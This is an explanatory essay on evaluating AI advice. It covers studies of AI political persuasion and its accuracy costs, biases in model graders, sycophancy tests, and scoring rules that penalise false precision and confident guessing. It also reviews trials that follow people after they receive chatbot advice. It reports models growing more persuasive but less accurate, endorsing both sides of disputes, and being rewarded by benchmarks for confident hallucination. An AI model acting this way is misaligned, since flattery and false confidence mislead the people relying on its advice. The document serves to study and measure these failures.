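Attitude change looks more objective than a rating because it measures a text's effect on people instead of their opinion of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of what produces attitude change in conversations with AI. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, then compared people's agreement with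 a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group. They also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its accuracy scores correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84, where 1 is perfect).

The table shows four changes that the researchers studied and how each affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
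|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 points | Fell for the most persuasive models, e.g. to 62% for GPT-4o, from 78% with other instructions |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
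| Training open models on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the person made little difference to persuasion (0.4 points). The number of factual claims the model made seemed to matter most. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims statistically explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The study didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so other effects of the instructions and training could explain part of this link.

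When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore heard about 15.5 accurate claims per conversation, compared with 4.7 in an average conversation, and about 6.6 inaccurate ones, roughly seven times the average of 0.9.

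The study found no evidence that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than when they told it to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across all the conditions, too, more inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the quantity of evidence without being able to tell how much of it is true. If so, an adviser scored on attitude change gets the same credit for a false claim as for a true one.

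### From political arguments to requested advice

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to personal advice. The models were persuading rather than advising, and the participants were paid to talk about issues they hadn't raised. Someone who asks whether to take a job may be more open to influence because they want an answer, or less open because they have more information about their own life than the model has.

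The role of factual claims seems more likely to carry over. A dozen figures make a reply look well informed to someone who can't check them, whether the subject is immigration or mortgages. Rubrics that reward coverage but miss errors nobody anticipated could make this worse. The finding about tailoring also fits the small effect of personalisation in the UK AI Security Institute's trial.

The second model in the table had learned to predict changes in people's opinions, and using it to choose replies made them more persuasive but less accurate. A company that trained an assistant to maximise how often users follow its advice would be doing much the same thing. The danger may grow as models improve, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now change people's minds better than even elite competitive debaters.

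### What model graders reward

Model graders can be biased towards length, style and their own writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested for a bias towards length by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the same list, which made them longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the longer answers 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 9% of the time. Current graders are probably closer to GPT-4 than to the other two, but the test is small enough to repeat with any new grader.

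Headings, bold text and a confident tone may raise an answer's score without improving the advice, and a grader may lower the score of an answer that honestly admits uncertainty. An evaluator can format the same answer in several ways and check whether its score changes.

A grader may also favour answers written by itself or a closely related model. To check for this, an evaluator can have two models mark both their own answers and each other's. Suppose model X gives its own answers 80 out of 100 and Y's answers 70, while Y gives X's answers 72 and its own 78. Each model scores itself higher, X by 10 points and Y by 6. Averaging the two graders' scores gives X 76 and Y 74, so most of each model's apparent lead was self-preference. The average is still unreliable if both graders share a bias, for example towards long answers, so the evaluator also needs people to mark a sample.

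Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. During training, one copy of Claude graded another's answers, and Claude also graded conversations in the study. The researchers checked a small sample by hand, and the improvement may well be real. But sycophancy that Claude fails to detect could remain after training and also be missed in the study.

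Narrow questions reduce these biases. Cheng's team asked a grader whether each reply endorsed the user's action, and Hackenburg's team asked whether each claim was accurate. Length and polish affect judgments on questions like these less than on "Which answer is better?"

### Tests that separate quality from appeal

The most direct test for sycophancy is a stricter version of the one about the flatmates' heating bill. It keeps every fact the same and changes only which person writes as "I", so the assistant has no good reason to reach different verdicts. In *ELEPHANT*, models told both sides they weren't in the wrong in 48% of cases.

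Suppose the assistant has to say which person is more at fault. Let b be the share of disputes in which it sides with whoever is asking both times, and n the share in which it sides against whoever is asking both times. In the remaining disputes, it gives the same verdict each time and so endorses one of the two people. Its overall endorsement rate is therefore:

endorsement rate = b + (1 − b − n) ÷ 2 = ½ + (b − n) ÷ 2

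Suppose both people in each dispute ask an assistant whether they are right. Let b be the share of disputes in which it endorses both people, and n the share in which it endorses neither. A consistent assistant endorses exactly half of the people who ask, and one with b = 40% and n = 0 endorses 70%. But an assistant with b = 20% and n = 20% also endorses exactly half, even though in 40% of disputes its verdict depends on who is asking. Evaluators should therefore report b and n as well as the overall endorsement rate.

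Another test measures how much an assistant's persuasiveness depends on being right. The evaluator chooses questions with a known answer, such as whether to use spare cash to pay off a credit card charging 22% interest or put it in a savings account paying 4%. The assistant tries to persuade some people to choose the right option and others to choose the wrong one, and a control group decides without the assistant. The evaluator should tell everyone the truth afterwards. In the invented results below, half of the control group chooses correctly.

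| | Forceful assistant | Restrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Choose correctly after an argument for the right option | 80% | 70% |
| Choose correctly after an argument for the wrong option | 30% | 45% |
| Pull towards the right option | 30 points | 20 points |
| Pull towards the wrong option | 20 points | 5 points |
| Average pull | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Extra pull when right | 10 points | 15 points |

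If we measure only attitude change, the forceful assistant looks twice as good as the restrained one. But the restrained assistant's influence depends more on whether it is right, because its good arguments change attitudes four times as much as its bad ones. Without feedback, the chatbots that Jones and colleagues tested were no more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong.

Which assistant leaves people better off depends on how often the two recommend the right option in normal use. If both are right 80% of the time, 70% of the forceful assistant's users choose correctly (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%), compared with 65% of the restrained one's. The two do equally well if both are right 60% of the time, and the restrained assistant does better below that.

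An evaluator can match two assistants' answers for length and style to find out how much of one assistant's lead comes from presentation. Suppose people prefer assistant A's answers to B's 62% of the time. An editor then cuts both sets to 150 words, removes the compliments and puts them in the same format, and the preference falls to 51%. Most of A's lead came from what the editor removed. An expert should check that the edited answers keep every recommendation and warning, since A's answers may have been longer because they contained more useful advice.

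People can rate the advice twice, once when they read it and again after learning more. For a practical question, the evaluator could reveal the correct answer. A man who has quarrelled with his brother could read the brother's account of the argument. If his rating of "You were right to protect yourself" then falls from 6 to 3 while his rating of "You owe him an apology" rises from 3 to 5, his first ratings mostly measured how welcome the advice was. The evaluator should reveal facts that bear on the quality of the advice, not how things happened to turn out.

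### Warmth and persuasive skill

These tests strip out some things that are part of good advice. The careful reply didn't help the woman with the bad manager because she stopped reading at "your priorities". Good doctors and friends think about how to say something as well as what to say, and someone who is frightened or grieving may need to feel understood before they can use any advice. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could also make assistants seem less empathetic and less useful, and people might then stop asking them.

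An assistant can be warm without agreeing. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from endorsement, so some people read a friendly reply that disapproved of their behaviour. Tone had no reliable effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship, so warmth didn't measurably distort their judgment or make the unwelcome advice more effective. One short reply may be too little to show such a benefit, which could depend on trust built over several conversations.

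Warmth and agreement may be harder to separate in training than in an experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their team that found training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that makes its assistant friendlier should therefore repeat its tests of accuracy and sycophancy.

A sensible approach is to credit warmth and persuasive skill only after an answer meets a minimum standard for accuracy, safety and fairness to people outside the conversation. For example, a man might ask about a brother he has avoided since an argument. "You were right to protect yourself" would fail if his own account showed that he had treated his brother badly, even if he liked the answer. "You owe him an apology" might pass, and so might "That argument clearly hurt you, and I can see why you stayed away. I still think you owe him an apology,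 and a short message tonight would be a start." If more people send a message after reading the longer reply, it is the better advice.

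## Scoring uncertainty so that false precision does not pay

A minimum standard for accuracy needs to cover how much an assistant claims to know as well as what it gets right. Suppose an assistant tells a woman with a final job interview, "You have a 73% chance of getting the job," when its only information is that her experience fits the advert and the employer is interviewing three people. That might justify "about even", but it isn't enough to distinguish 73% from 65%, so the figure is false precision.

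One result can't expose it, so whether false precision pays depends on how the evaluator scores large numbers of answers.

### How ordinary scoring invites it

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other uses a language model to grade answers out of ten, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

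Rubrics for advice can reward false precision if they give points for an exact figure or a firm recommendation and none for "I can't tell from this".

Even a scale meant to reward honesty can favour overstatement. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project that generates training data for language models, has a grader rate honesty in five steps. From worst to best, they are roughly: wrong and confident, wrong and unconfident, "I don't know", right but uncertain, and right and confident. Suppose the steps are worth 1 to 5 points, and the assistant's chance of being right is p. Its expected scores are:

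- sounding confident: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p
- hedging: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- "I don't know": 3

A confident answer, an ordinary hedge and "I don't know" all have the same expected score at p = 0.5. Above that, sounding confident scores best, and below it, "I don't know" does. An assistant that is 55% sure therefore scores best by sounding certain, and an ordinary hedge is never the best choice. The top step also covers answers that "precisely express uncertainty", but a grader who sees a single answer can't tell whether "55%" was the right figure.

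### Why people like narrow ranges

People face a similar temptation when they give estimates. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarse estimate is more likely to contain the truth, but it gives the listener less information.

In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The researchers told them the answer was 159, which only the wide range contains, but 90% still judged the narrow range better.

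There is some sense in this. The middle of the narrow range (145) is 14 away from the truth (159), and the middle of the wide one (175) is 16 away, so the narrow range was slightly closer as well as more useful. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, suggest dividing the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the range's width, so that an error is judged against the precision the adviser claimed. "120 to 140" then scores 29 ÷ 20, or about 1.5, and "130 to 132" scores 28 ÷ 2 = 14. The second score is much worse, though the error is about the same size, because the adviser claimed much more precision.

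The people giving the estimates also make their ranges too narrow. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, on 42 general knowledge questions such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time, and a typical participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Other participants, who answered as they would if a friend had asked in conversation, gave ranges of about the same width.

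Yaniv and Foster suggest that timing is part of the reason. Listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but they find out later, if at all, whether it was accurate. The same is true of users who rate an assistant's answer as soon as they read it. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than they could be confident in, and that a "don't know" option gave them a way to avoid this. An assistant will use that option only if it earns some credit.

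### Answers that an assistant may withhold

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is how sure the assistant should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) = p − t. Answering therefore beats the zero for "I don't know" only if p is greater than t.

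A wrong answer costs 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if t is 0.75 and 9 points if t is 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

The penalty can change which model looks better. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* reports OpenAI's results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply the rule to those results.

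| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| "I don't know" | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

With a penalty of 3, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing. This comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody had told the models about a penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore put the scoring rule in the question itself. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The models withheld more answers as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

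The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. When the question didn't mention scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but the published scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

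Later studies have used versions of the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so at t = 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The break-even point stays the same. According to the paper, the rule gives a model an incentive to withhold weak answers but doesn't ensure that it can identify them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) states the penalty and has the model report its confidence. This can reveal contradictions, such as a model answering when the penalty is 3 despite reporting only 60% confidence.

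If nobody states a penalty for wrong answers, the model has to use its own confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer did about 3.3 times as much harm as a right one did good (0.77 ÷ 0.23). It may be reasonable for a question about parking rules, but it is too low for one about taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

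An evaluator of advice should therefore set t separately for each type of question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so evaluators should also test whether an assistant becomes more careful without being told to. There is some reason to doubt that it will. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people are more likely to hedge when the consequences are serious, as with a poor financial decision. But *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. The test questions should therefore vary in severity and in how anxious the user sounds.

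### Probabilities and the Brier score

A threshold of 75% doesn't distinguish an assistant that is 76% sure from one that is 99% sure. If the assistant states a probability, the evaluator can use the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 73% forecast scores 0.27² ≈ 0.07 if the woman gets the job and 0.73² ≈ 0.53 if she doesn't.

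Suppose the assistant believes that the chance is p but says f. Its expected cost is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the assistant says, and it is smallest when f = p. Saying 73% while believing 50% adds 0.23², or about 0.05. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

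The Brier score is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a model state its confidence, then rewards it as if it had answered at every threshold below that confidence and abstained at every threshold above it. If a right answer scores 1 − t at threshold t, a wrong one scores −t, and all thresholds from 0 to 1 have equal weight, then an answer with confidence f scores f − f²/2 in total if it is right and −f²/2 if it is wrong. Both totals equal half of o − (f − o)², where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and (f − o)² is the Brier score. The confidence that maximizes the expected reward therefore also minimizes the expected Brier score.

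Over many forecasts, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, the evaluator groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall, so it measures how well the assistant tells likely cases from unlikely ones. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall rate, and is the same for every assistant given the same questions.

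Suppose 100 people ask about their chances of getting a job, and 50 of them succeed. Base uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| What the assistant says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50%" to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "80%" to 50 people (40 succeed) and "20%" to the rest (10 succeed) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| "95%" and "5%" to the same two groups | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
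| "73%" to 50 people (25 succeed) and "41%" to the rest (25 succeed) | 0.03 | 0 | 0.28 |

The assistant that says "73%" and "41%" sounds the most exact, but it scores worse than one that says "50%" to everyone, because its figures contain no information about who will succeed.

Extra digits barely affect the score. If the right figure is 70%, saying 73% worsens the expected score by only 0.0009. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) defends exact figures on the grounds that a reader can't always tell whether a round number is an approximation. Lewis recommends keeping the exact figure and saying how firm it is, for example "73%, but I'd change that a lot if I knew who else they were seeing". This is a good habit for forecasters writing for one another, but most users take exact numbers as a sign of confidence, so an assistant that gives the exact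 figure without saying how firm it is will mislead them.

An evaluator can check whether the last digit of an assistant's percentages is informative by rounding them all to the nearest ten and scoring them again. If the Brier score doesn't get worse, the digit probably wasn't informative. The check needs thousands of forecasts, because rounding away informative digits adds only about 0.0008 to the score on average (0.1² ÷ 12).

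### Ranges and the interval score

Many practical questions call for a quantity. Suppose a man asks how long his flat will take to sell. One assistant says 95 to 105 days and another says 70 to 140, and both say that they are 80% sure. The interval score charges for the width of the range and for any miss:

cost = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the truth

The distance is zero if the truth is inside the range. α is how often the truth should fall outside it, which is 0.2 for an 80% range, so each day of distance adds a penalty of 10.

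| | 95 to 105 days | 70 to 140 days |
|---|---|---|
| The flat sells on day 120 | 10 + 10 × 15 = 160 | 70 |
| The flat sells on day 101 | 10 | 70 |

The narrow range scores better by 60 if the flat sells on day 101 and worse by 90 if it sells on day 120. If those were the only two possible sale dates, the narrow range would be the better choice only if the chance of a sale on day 101 were above 60%.

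The multiplier of 10 rewards an honest 80% range. Raising the upper end by one day always adds 1 to the score for width, but takes 10 off the penalty if the sale comes later than that. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score until the chance of a later sale has fallen to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, which leaves 80% in the middle. According to R-universe's *Prediction scores*, the score is lowest for short ranges with the intended coverage.

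The rule also helps interpret the United Nations study. If both estimates were 80% ranges, "140 to 150" would get a penalty of 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 and "50 to 300" a penalty of 250, so the narrow range, which 90% preferred, would score better. If they were 95% ranges, each country by which the range missed the true number would add 40 instead of 10, and the narrow range would score worse, with a penalty of 370 against 250. An evaluator can't say which range is better without knowing how sure the adviser claimed to be, so the question should ask for a range with a stated coverage.

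Interval scores for days and pounds can't be averaged together. One solution is to divide each score by the score of a simple reference range, such as the middle 80% of selling times for similar flats last year. This also shows whether the assistant's ranges improve on those based on public figures.

### Finding the confidence in ordinary prose

Most advice contains few percentages or ranges, so the evaluator has to judge how confident the text sounds. The usual method is to split an answer into separate claims, give each one a confidence based on its wording, check whether it is true, and apply the Brier score. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 2 for the first two steps on short biographies. The model copied any stated percentages and converted phrases such as "fairly sure" using the probabilities that people in an earlier study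 had assigned to them.

More recent work has graders judge the wording directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models rate a sentence's confidence from 0 to 100 and combines their ratings to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. It tells them to ignore what they know about the subject, which is sensible because a grader that knows a claim is false might read more doubt into it. Under the grading prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the grader records an empty claim with a decisiveness of 1.0, the highest possible, when an answer dodges the question. Evaluators who use this prompt should count dodges separately so that they aren't scored as decisive answers.

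A claim can turn out to be true and still be more precise than the evidence justified, so the evaluator should also compare the claim's precision with the information the assistant had. Suppose the woman with the interview had pasted in the job advert and an email from the employer, and the assistant gave her three pieces of advice.

| What the assistant said | What it had to go on | What this supports |
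|---|---|---|
| "You have a 73% chance." | Three finalists, and her experience fits | "Perhaps about even" |
| "They'll call on Tuesday." | An email promising a decision "early next week" | "Probably by Wednesday" |
| "Ask for £42,000." | An advertised salary of £38,000 to £44,000 | "Ask for something in the upper half" |

"£42,000" is easier to defend than the other two because she has to name a specific figure. It becomes false precision only if the assistant implies that £41,000 or £43,000 would be a mistake.

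Asking the same question ten times is an easy extra check for false precision. If an assistant puts a chance at 73% but its repeated answers range from 55% to 85%, the "3" is meaningless. Consistent answers prove little, since an assistant can give the same baseless figure every time.

Band and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't require anyone to interpret the wording. They define a text as well calibrated if people who read it make well-calibrated forecasts. They turned trivia questions with known answers into requests for paragraphs on the same subjects. A reader saw only the paragraph and the original question, and gave a probability for each possible answer. The researchers then checked how often answers that readers thought were, for example, 70% likely were right.

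They used the same idea to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. First, they had it write many paragraphs on the same subject and taught it to express more confidence in claims that appeared in more of them. Then they rewarded it when a simulated reader made good forecasts from its text. People who read its text made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from a version trained only to be correct, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate.

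To apply this to advice, an evaluator could show people an assistant's answers about a hundred different flats, ask them for the probability that each will sell within 120 days, and calculate the Brier score of their forecasts. This would catch an assistant that uses "likely" for a 60% chance but leaves its readers 90% sure. However, Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which real users won't do, so the test is worth running both with and without that instruction.

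### How graders treat hedged answers

A good scoring rule is of little use if the grader marks answers down for admitting doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The graders were given the right answer and only had to judge whether the response was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without a hedge, but 73.7% with one. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo instead accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged.

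Hedges can also reverse a grader's ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in seven other models that graded job interviews on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28, and hedged answers with the same content averaged 2.61. Some of this gap may be defensible, since an employer may care about a candidate's manner. But the models also criticized hedged answers more often for lacking detail (in 60 of 66 interviews, compared with 53 of 66 for confident answers).

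The evidence about human graders is mixed. In the 2024 study, nine people judged the same kinds of answers as the models did, and were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers. Both could be true, because the nine judges could check each response against the right answer, while annotators comparing two responses often can't, so they have more reason to rely on tone.

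None of these graders is current, so an evaluator should repeat the test on current ones by writing a hedged version of each of a few hundred answers and comparing its mark with the original's. If hedging lowers the marks, the evaluator can score correctness and confidence separately. The grader marks each claim with the hedges removed, and the Brier score then measures how closely the assistant's expressed confidence matched those marks.

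### Does this reward vagueness?

If precise claims are risky, an assistant might learn to say as little as possible. There is some evidence for this concern. Band and colleagues found that their model's biographies were more accurate partly because the model made less precise claims, which still counted as correct. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader's reaction to the news that GPT-5-thinking-mini would answer "I don't know" more than half the time: "Nobody would use something that did that".

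That figure comes from a test full of obscure questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president. Everyday questions should produce far fewer refusals. GPT-5-thinking-mini was also right on 46% of the questions it answered (22 of 48), compared with 24% for o4-mini (24 of 99).

The scoring rules penalise empty hedging. An assistant that withholds every answer scores zero, so any assistant that is right more than t of the time when it answers will beat it. An assistant that says "50%" to every job applicant doesn't distinguish between them, and gets a worse Brier score (0.25) than a better-informed assistant (0.16). A range of 0 to 1,000 days for the flat will almost always contain the true figure, but its width incurs a penalty of 1,000.

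Assistants can evade scoring more easily in prose, because an answer such as "every sale is different" gives no range to score. The evaluator can give any answer without a range the same penalty as the reference range. If similar flats usually took between 30 and 250 days to sell and this one sells on day 120, the vague answer receives a penalty of 220, compared with 70 for "70 to 140 days". An assistant then gains nothing by withholding a range unless it knows no more than the public figures.

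Evaluators should also require an uncertain answer to include a next step. The step should either protect the person whichever way things turn out or reduce the uncertainty, in which case the answer should also say how the result would change the decision. The man selling his flat might be told, "Probably 70 to 140 days, so don't agree a moving date until you have a buyer. Ask the agent how long the last five flats in your building took, and if it was under 80 days, you can plan for the shorter end." "Consult a professional" shouldn't earn the point by itself, since an assistant could add it to any answer.

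### Moral questions

These rules all compare a forecast with an outcome that later becomes known. Suppose an assistant tells the man with the ageing mother, "There's a 73% chance that moving her into a care home would be wrong." No later event will settle whether the move was wrong. If she is happy there, he may still have broken his promise, and if she is miserable, moving her may still have been the best choice. The percentage isn't meaningless, because someone can be more or less sure of a moral view, but an evaluator has no value of o to put into the Brier score and cannot tell a well-calibrated 73% from an invented one.

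The evaluator can still score the practical parts of the answer, such as the chance that his mother will fall again within a year, as ordinary forecasts.

An evaluator can also ask the assistant to forecast how a panel of experts would divide. Suppose it predicts that 70% of a panel of 20 would support the move, and 12 of them (60%) do. If each panelist counts as a separate event, the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25, close to the 0.24 for a perfect forecast of 60%. An assistant that treats the case as obvious and predicts 95% would score 0.36. The evaluator needs many cases, because another panel of 20 could easily have split 50–50 or 70–30.

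This measures whether the assistant knows how contested a question is, not whether its advice is good. But it does provide a standard for how confident the assistant should sound. For example, "you should clearly move her" is too strong if informed people are evenly split.

Word lists can roughly check how certain an assistant sounds across many answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges such as "perhaps" and "unclear", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely", in models' moral verdicts, skipping any that come just after "not" or a similar word. An evaluator could compare the counts for cases that divide the panel with the counts for cases where it agrees. If "clearly" is just as common in both, the assistant's expressed certainty does not vary with how contested the question is. But a word count will miss some overstatement, because a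 sentence like "You must keep your promise" contains no listed booster.

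## Trials that follow people after they receive advice

An assistant could state its confidence perfectly and still not help the people who ask it for advice. They might misread the advice, ignore it, or follow it without solving their problem. To find out whether the advice helps, an evaluator has to choose at random who receives it and who doesn't, then check on both groups later.

Random assignment matters because people who follow advice differ from people who don't. In the UK AI Security Institute trial, participants who said they had followed a chatbot's advice on a personal problem gained more in well-being than those who hadn't. The same was true in the control group, whose chatbot had only discussed their hobbies, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked. People who follow suggestions of any kind may be more motivated, or more inclined to give researchers positive answers.

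### The UK AI Security Institute trial

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about a hobby. The eight groups covered every combination of three factors: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether those instructions asked for concrete, actionable advice, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

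By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Asking it for actionable advice made no reliable difference.

The 16-point gap between the advice and hobby groups is hard to interpret because the hobby group got much less advice. Roughly 40% of the chatbot's messages contained advice in the hobby chats, and roughly 90% did in the others. Suppose people have a 20% chance of following each suggestion, and say yes if they followed any of them. Then 59% of people would say yes after four suggestions (1 − 0.8⁴) and 87% after nine. The number of suggestions alone could therefore produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The number of suggestions may also explain the result for actionable advice, because most messages already contained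 advice and the instruction raised that share by only about 2 percentage points.

People seemed just as willing to follow advice when more was at stake. A model rated the most important recommendation in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't become more careful when a mistake would have worse consequences. They may be right, but the advice people followed may not have been the recommendation that the model rated. For example, someone whose chatbot suggested a trial separation from her husband and a walk every evening could truthfully say she had followed its advice if she had only taken a few walks.

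The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and work, into one well-being score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were about 0.09 standard deviations worse off than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

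Luettgau and colleagues write in their discussion that the conversations "temporarily boosted well-being", although they found a drop relative to the control group. Both could be true. If hobby chats raised well-being by 0.15 and advice raised it by 0.06, both groups would have improved, but the advice group would be 0.09 behind. The relative drop is the safer finding. Every group used a chatbot, so a rise in both groups might have come from something else, such as answering the same questions twice.

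### Checking the advice for harm

A second model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, checked GPT-4o's messages before participants saw them. The researchers trained it on about 6,700 examples of advice that licensed professionals, including clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, had rated from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). The model chose the correct rating 70% of the time and distinguished safe from harmful advice 96% of the time.

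The 96% somewhat overstates the grader's accuracy because the test compared levels 0 and 1 with levels 3 and 4, leaving out the borderline cases at level 2. The professionals also disagreed a lot, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.11 and 0.35, depending on the field. The researchers excluded the ratings of the least consistent professionals and the examples on which the rest disagreed most. The 96% therefore applies to relatively clear cases, and real advice includes many unclear ones.

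The researchers read the messages that the grader had flagged and judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. This count doesn't include any harmful messages that the grader missed.

Reassuringly few messages were harmful, but harmless advice can still be useless. "Talk to someone you trust" would pass this filter in almost any conversation. The trial therefore provides good evidence that the advice was mostly safe, but much less evidence that it was good. Because of the filter, the trial also can't show how harmful advice affects the people who receive it.

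### The comparison group and the length of the trial

A chat about hobbies is a demanding comparison, because any pleasant conversation might improve people's mood. An evaluator can use it to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of having somebody or something to talk to, but not to find out whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

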